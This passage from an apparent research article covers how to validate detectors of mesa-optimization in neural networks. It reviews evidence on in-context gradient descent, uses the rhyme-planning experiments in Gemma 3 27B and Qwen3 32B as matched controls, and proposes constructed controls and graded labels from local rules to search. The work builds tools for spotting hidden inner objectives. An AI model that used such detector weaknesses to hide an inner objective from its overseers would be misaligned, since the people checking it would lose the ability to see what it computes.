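Gradient descent does this by repeatedly changing Φ a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. An attention layer can take such a step. For example, in the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is twice the one before. If the estimate of this multiplier starts at 0, the error initially falls at a rate of 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 as the estimate rises. A step of size 0.2 moves the estimate to 0.2 × 10 = 2, which predicts 8 as the next number.

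Attention can reach the same prediction directly. It multiplies the current number, 4, by each earlier number and uses the product to weight the number that followed. The pair 1, 2 contributes 0.2 × (4 × 1) × 2 = 1.6, and the pair 2, 4 contributes 0.2 × (4 × 2) × 4 = 6.4. The total is again 8.

The evidence is strongest for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that suits this calculation. After training, its weights almost exactly matched those von Oswald and colleagues had derived for a gradient step. They could also describe a deeper network of this kind with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200. For standard transformers with seven layers, they rely more on probes and on comparing errors. As the sequence grew longer, the network's errors fell almost exactly as they would for seven steps of their proposed procedure. This is weaker evidence than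 matching weights, because two different procedures can have similar errors.

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues would count gradient descent as optimization, but a single step from a fixed starting point is a borderline case. The layer that performs this step computes a weighted sum without evaluating the error of any estimate, so the objective may exist only in the researchers' description of the layer. A network that improves its estimate over many layers comes closer to search. Anyone who tests a detector on such networks has to decide beforehand whether it should flag them.

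### Challenges to in-context gradient descent

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the first items of its training sequences meet certain statistical conditions. In general, however, it learns something else. Even when it does learn the gradient step, this may not be enough to predict the next item correctly, for example when the first items follow a standard normal distribution.

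In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a GPT-2-style network on a related task. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples of a linear function with 20 inputs. During training, the inputs varied in only ten of the 20 directions. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting such a function, also works in the other ten directions if the prompt contains enough examples, but the network failed there. Even on inputs like those in training, its error stayed orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

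These results are strong evidence against a general least-squares solver in the network, but weaker evidence against a few gradient steps with constants tuned to the training data, because such steps can also fail when the data change. In the illustration, a step size of 0.2 gives the correct multiplier for the sequence 1, 2, 4, but for 1, 3, 9 it gives 6 instead of 3.

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) report a result that is harder to explain in this way. They made the target values ten times larger but left the scale of the equations unchanged, so a step size that worked in training should have kept working. The squared error after a fixed number of gradient steps from zero would grow a hundredfold, but the error of their 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 10⁸. They also found little improvement between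 32 and 64 layers, although a network that took one gradient step per layer should have become much more precise. One reason they give is that standard attention is bad at exact multiplication, which gradient descent requires.

Failures on unfamiliar data can have other causes. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, 2025) traced failures on polynomial functions partly to the final normalization step, which limits the size of the network's outputs. Even a network with a sound procedure would give wrong answers beyond that limit. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) compared mechanisms by altering examples in a prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction. Given examples altered to mislead transformers, least squares often made quite different predictions, which suggests that the two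 use the examples differently.

A network can also find the least-squares answer without gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes how a small transformer can use its normalization layers to calculate the answer from a formula. Some of the trained networks mainly used this method, with another mechanism improving the fit. A network that applies the formula would be a negative control, while one that reaches the same answer by many gradient steps would be a positive case, even though their outputs might be almost identical.

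It is even less clear whether large language models optimize in context. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the earlier studies trained networks on the same kind of problem they tested them on, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. They compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with gradient descent on the same examples. Gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA-7B's output changes with the order. They conclude that the equivalence of the two remains an open hypothesis. A post on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, similarly disputes that an earlier paper by von Oswald's group explains how GPT models learn from a few examples. In August 2026, *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of large pretrained models,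 still described the theory of in-context learning as unsettled.

Nobody therefore knows whether Llama 3 8B runs an optimizer when its prompt contains 20 examples of an unknown function. The label "Llama 3 8B does not search when it completes bare additions" is defensible because it covers only the prompts that researchers studied. Without the restriction to bare additions, the label would be too broad.

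A label of this kind suits detectors that examine activations on a particular prompt, but not those that examine only the weights, because the weights contain everything the model can do. If a weight-based detector raised an alarm on Llama 3 8B, it might have found a procedure that the model never uses for addition, so researchers could not count the alarm as false. Weight-based detectors need controls that perform a single task, such as Othello-GPT.

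### Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B as a matched pair

The rhyme experiments offer a more closely matched comparison, though Ma and Rui did not propose it as a test for detectors, so its use here is an inference from their results. Probes can predict the coming rhyme at the line break in both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, but patching the line break redirects the rhyme only in Gemma. The models are similar in size, with 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions in Gemma, and 64 layers and 5,120 dimensions in Qwen. Both also rhyme well enough that patching the last word of the first line redirects the rhyme in most samples.

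Suppose that someone builds a detector for planning at the line break and runs it on the same couplets in both models:

| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The detector responds to information whether or not the model uses it |
| Alarm | Silent | The detector may respond to planning at this position |
| Silent | Silent | The detector misses this kind of planning |

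An ordinary probe would give the result in the first row, so Qwen3 32B is a much harder control than a network with random weights, which contains no rhyme information that could mislead a detector.

A detector could still pass by responding to some other difference between the models, such as their tokenizers. Gemma 3 12B would help rule this out, because it shares the 27B model's tokenizer but does not use the line break. The comma in Gemma 3 27B is an even closer control, because it comes right before the line break in the same network, but patching it has almost no effect in any layer. A detector that responds at the line break but not at the comma can't be relying on differences between models.

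The labels depend on patching, so a detector that uses patching would not be independent of them. Ma and Rui checked that the effect was specific to the rhyme by replacing activations at the last word of the first line with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme then almost never appeared, whereas with real patches its rate reached 96% in Gemma 3 27B and 90% in Qwen3 32B. But they note that patching might give a representation an influence it does not normally have, in which case even Gemma's label would be wrong.

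The pair tests whether a detector can distinguish stored information from information that the model uses at one position. One positive model is far too few to measure how often the detector misses planning. The pair also does not show that Qwen3 32B never plans, because the model may choose words later in the line to suit the rhyme.

The pair also provides no evidence about search or an inner objective. In Gemma 3 27B, a few attention heads copy the rhyme to the line break, which doesn't involve comparing candidates. On present evidence, a search detector should return a negative result for both models. A positive result for Gemma alone would probably mean that the detector was responding to planning rather than search.

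### Controls that researchers build themselves

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty about labels by constructing the network. They can write a short program that does not search and compile it into a transformer's weights, so they know every step the network takes. They can also construct positive cases, such as the weights that von Oswald and colleagues derived for a gradient step, though a single step may not count as search.

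But constructed networks tend to look artificial. Shen and colleagues calculated that, at the scale of LLaMA-7B, some of the weight matrices in the gradient construction would be more than 99.99% zeros. The corresponding matrices in real language models contain far fewer weights close to zero. A detector could give negative results on compiled networks simply because their weights are so sparse and orderly, and then give false positives on ordinary networks. A good detector would need to give negative results on compiled networks, but those results would be far from sufficient to show that it works.

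Researchers could also generate 299 networks with random weights, in the same sizes and architectures as real models, to bound a detector's false-alarm rate below 1%. The bound would apply only to random networks, but it would still be useful against detectors flexible enough to find search in anything, such as those that rely on an arbitrarily complex mapping.

A compromise would be to train many small networks on tasks where researchers can verify the whole procedure. The two-layer transformer of Exoo and colleagues comes close, since its MLP on its own adds correctly on almost every possible input. Such networks have ordinary trained weights, and their labels are more certain than those of large language models. But they are much smaller than the models people worry about, so natural controls in large models are still necessary.

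### Graded labels

Dividing networks into those that search and those that do not hides much of what the seven cases have in common with search. A detector might confuse search with planning but never with simple rules, for example. Four grades would make such errors visible:

| Grade | What the network does | What would support the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules | Many separate conditions add to the output | Removing a rule affects mainly the inputs it covers | Legal moves in Othello-GPT |
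| Composition | One step uses the result of another | Replacing the intermediate result changes the answer to match | The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Haiku |
| Planning | A representation of a later word or move affects an earlier choice | Changing the later word or move changes what leads up to it | The carrot couplet in Haiku; Leela on tactical puzzles |
| Search | The network scores candidates against an objective and selects by score | Changing the objective changes which of the same candidates it selects | TreeQN |

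Each label would apply to one network on one kind of input and would include the strength of the evidence. The planning label would be less certain for Gemma 3 27B than for Haiku, because Ma and Rui did not test whether the stored rhyme affects the words before it. Leela's label might change from planning to search if someone showed that it chooses among lines of play by score.

The grades do not form a strict hierarchy. A network that fits a function to the examples in its prompt by many gradient steps would belong under search, but it does not plan, because it represents no later word or move. A network can also combine grades on the same input, as Haiku does when a stored link and a chain of facts both lead to "Austin". Its label should then name the highest grade for which there is evidence, because a detector might respond to that computation.

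Researchers could then report a detector's alarm rate separately for each grade. Suppose a detector raises alarms on 2% of networks that use local rules, 70% of those that plan and 80% of those that search. Its overall false-alarm rate would be 8.8% if nine-tenths of the controls used local rules and one-tenth planned, but 36% if there were equal numbers of each. The separate rates would show that the detector responds mainly to planning and can hardly distinguish planning from search.
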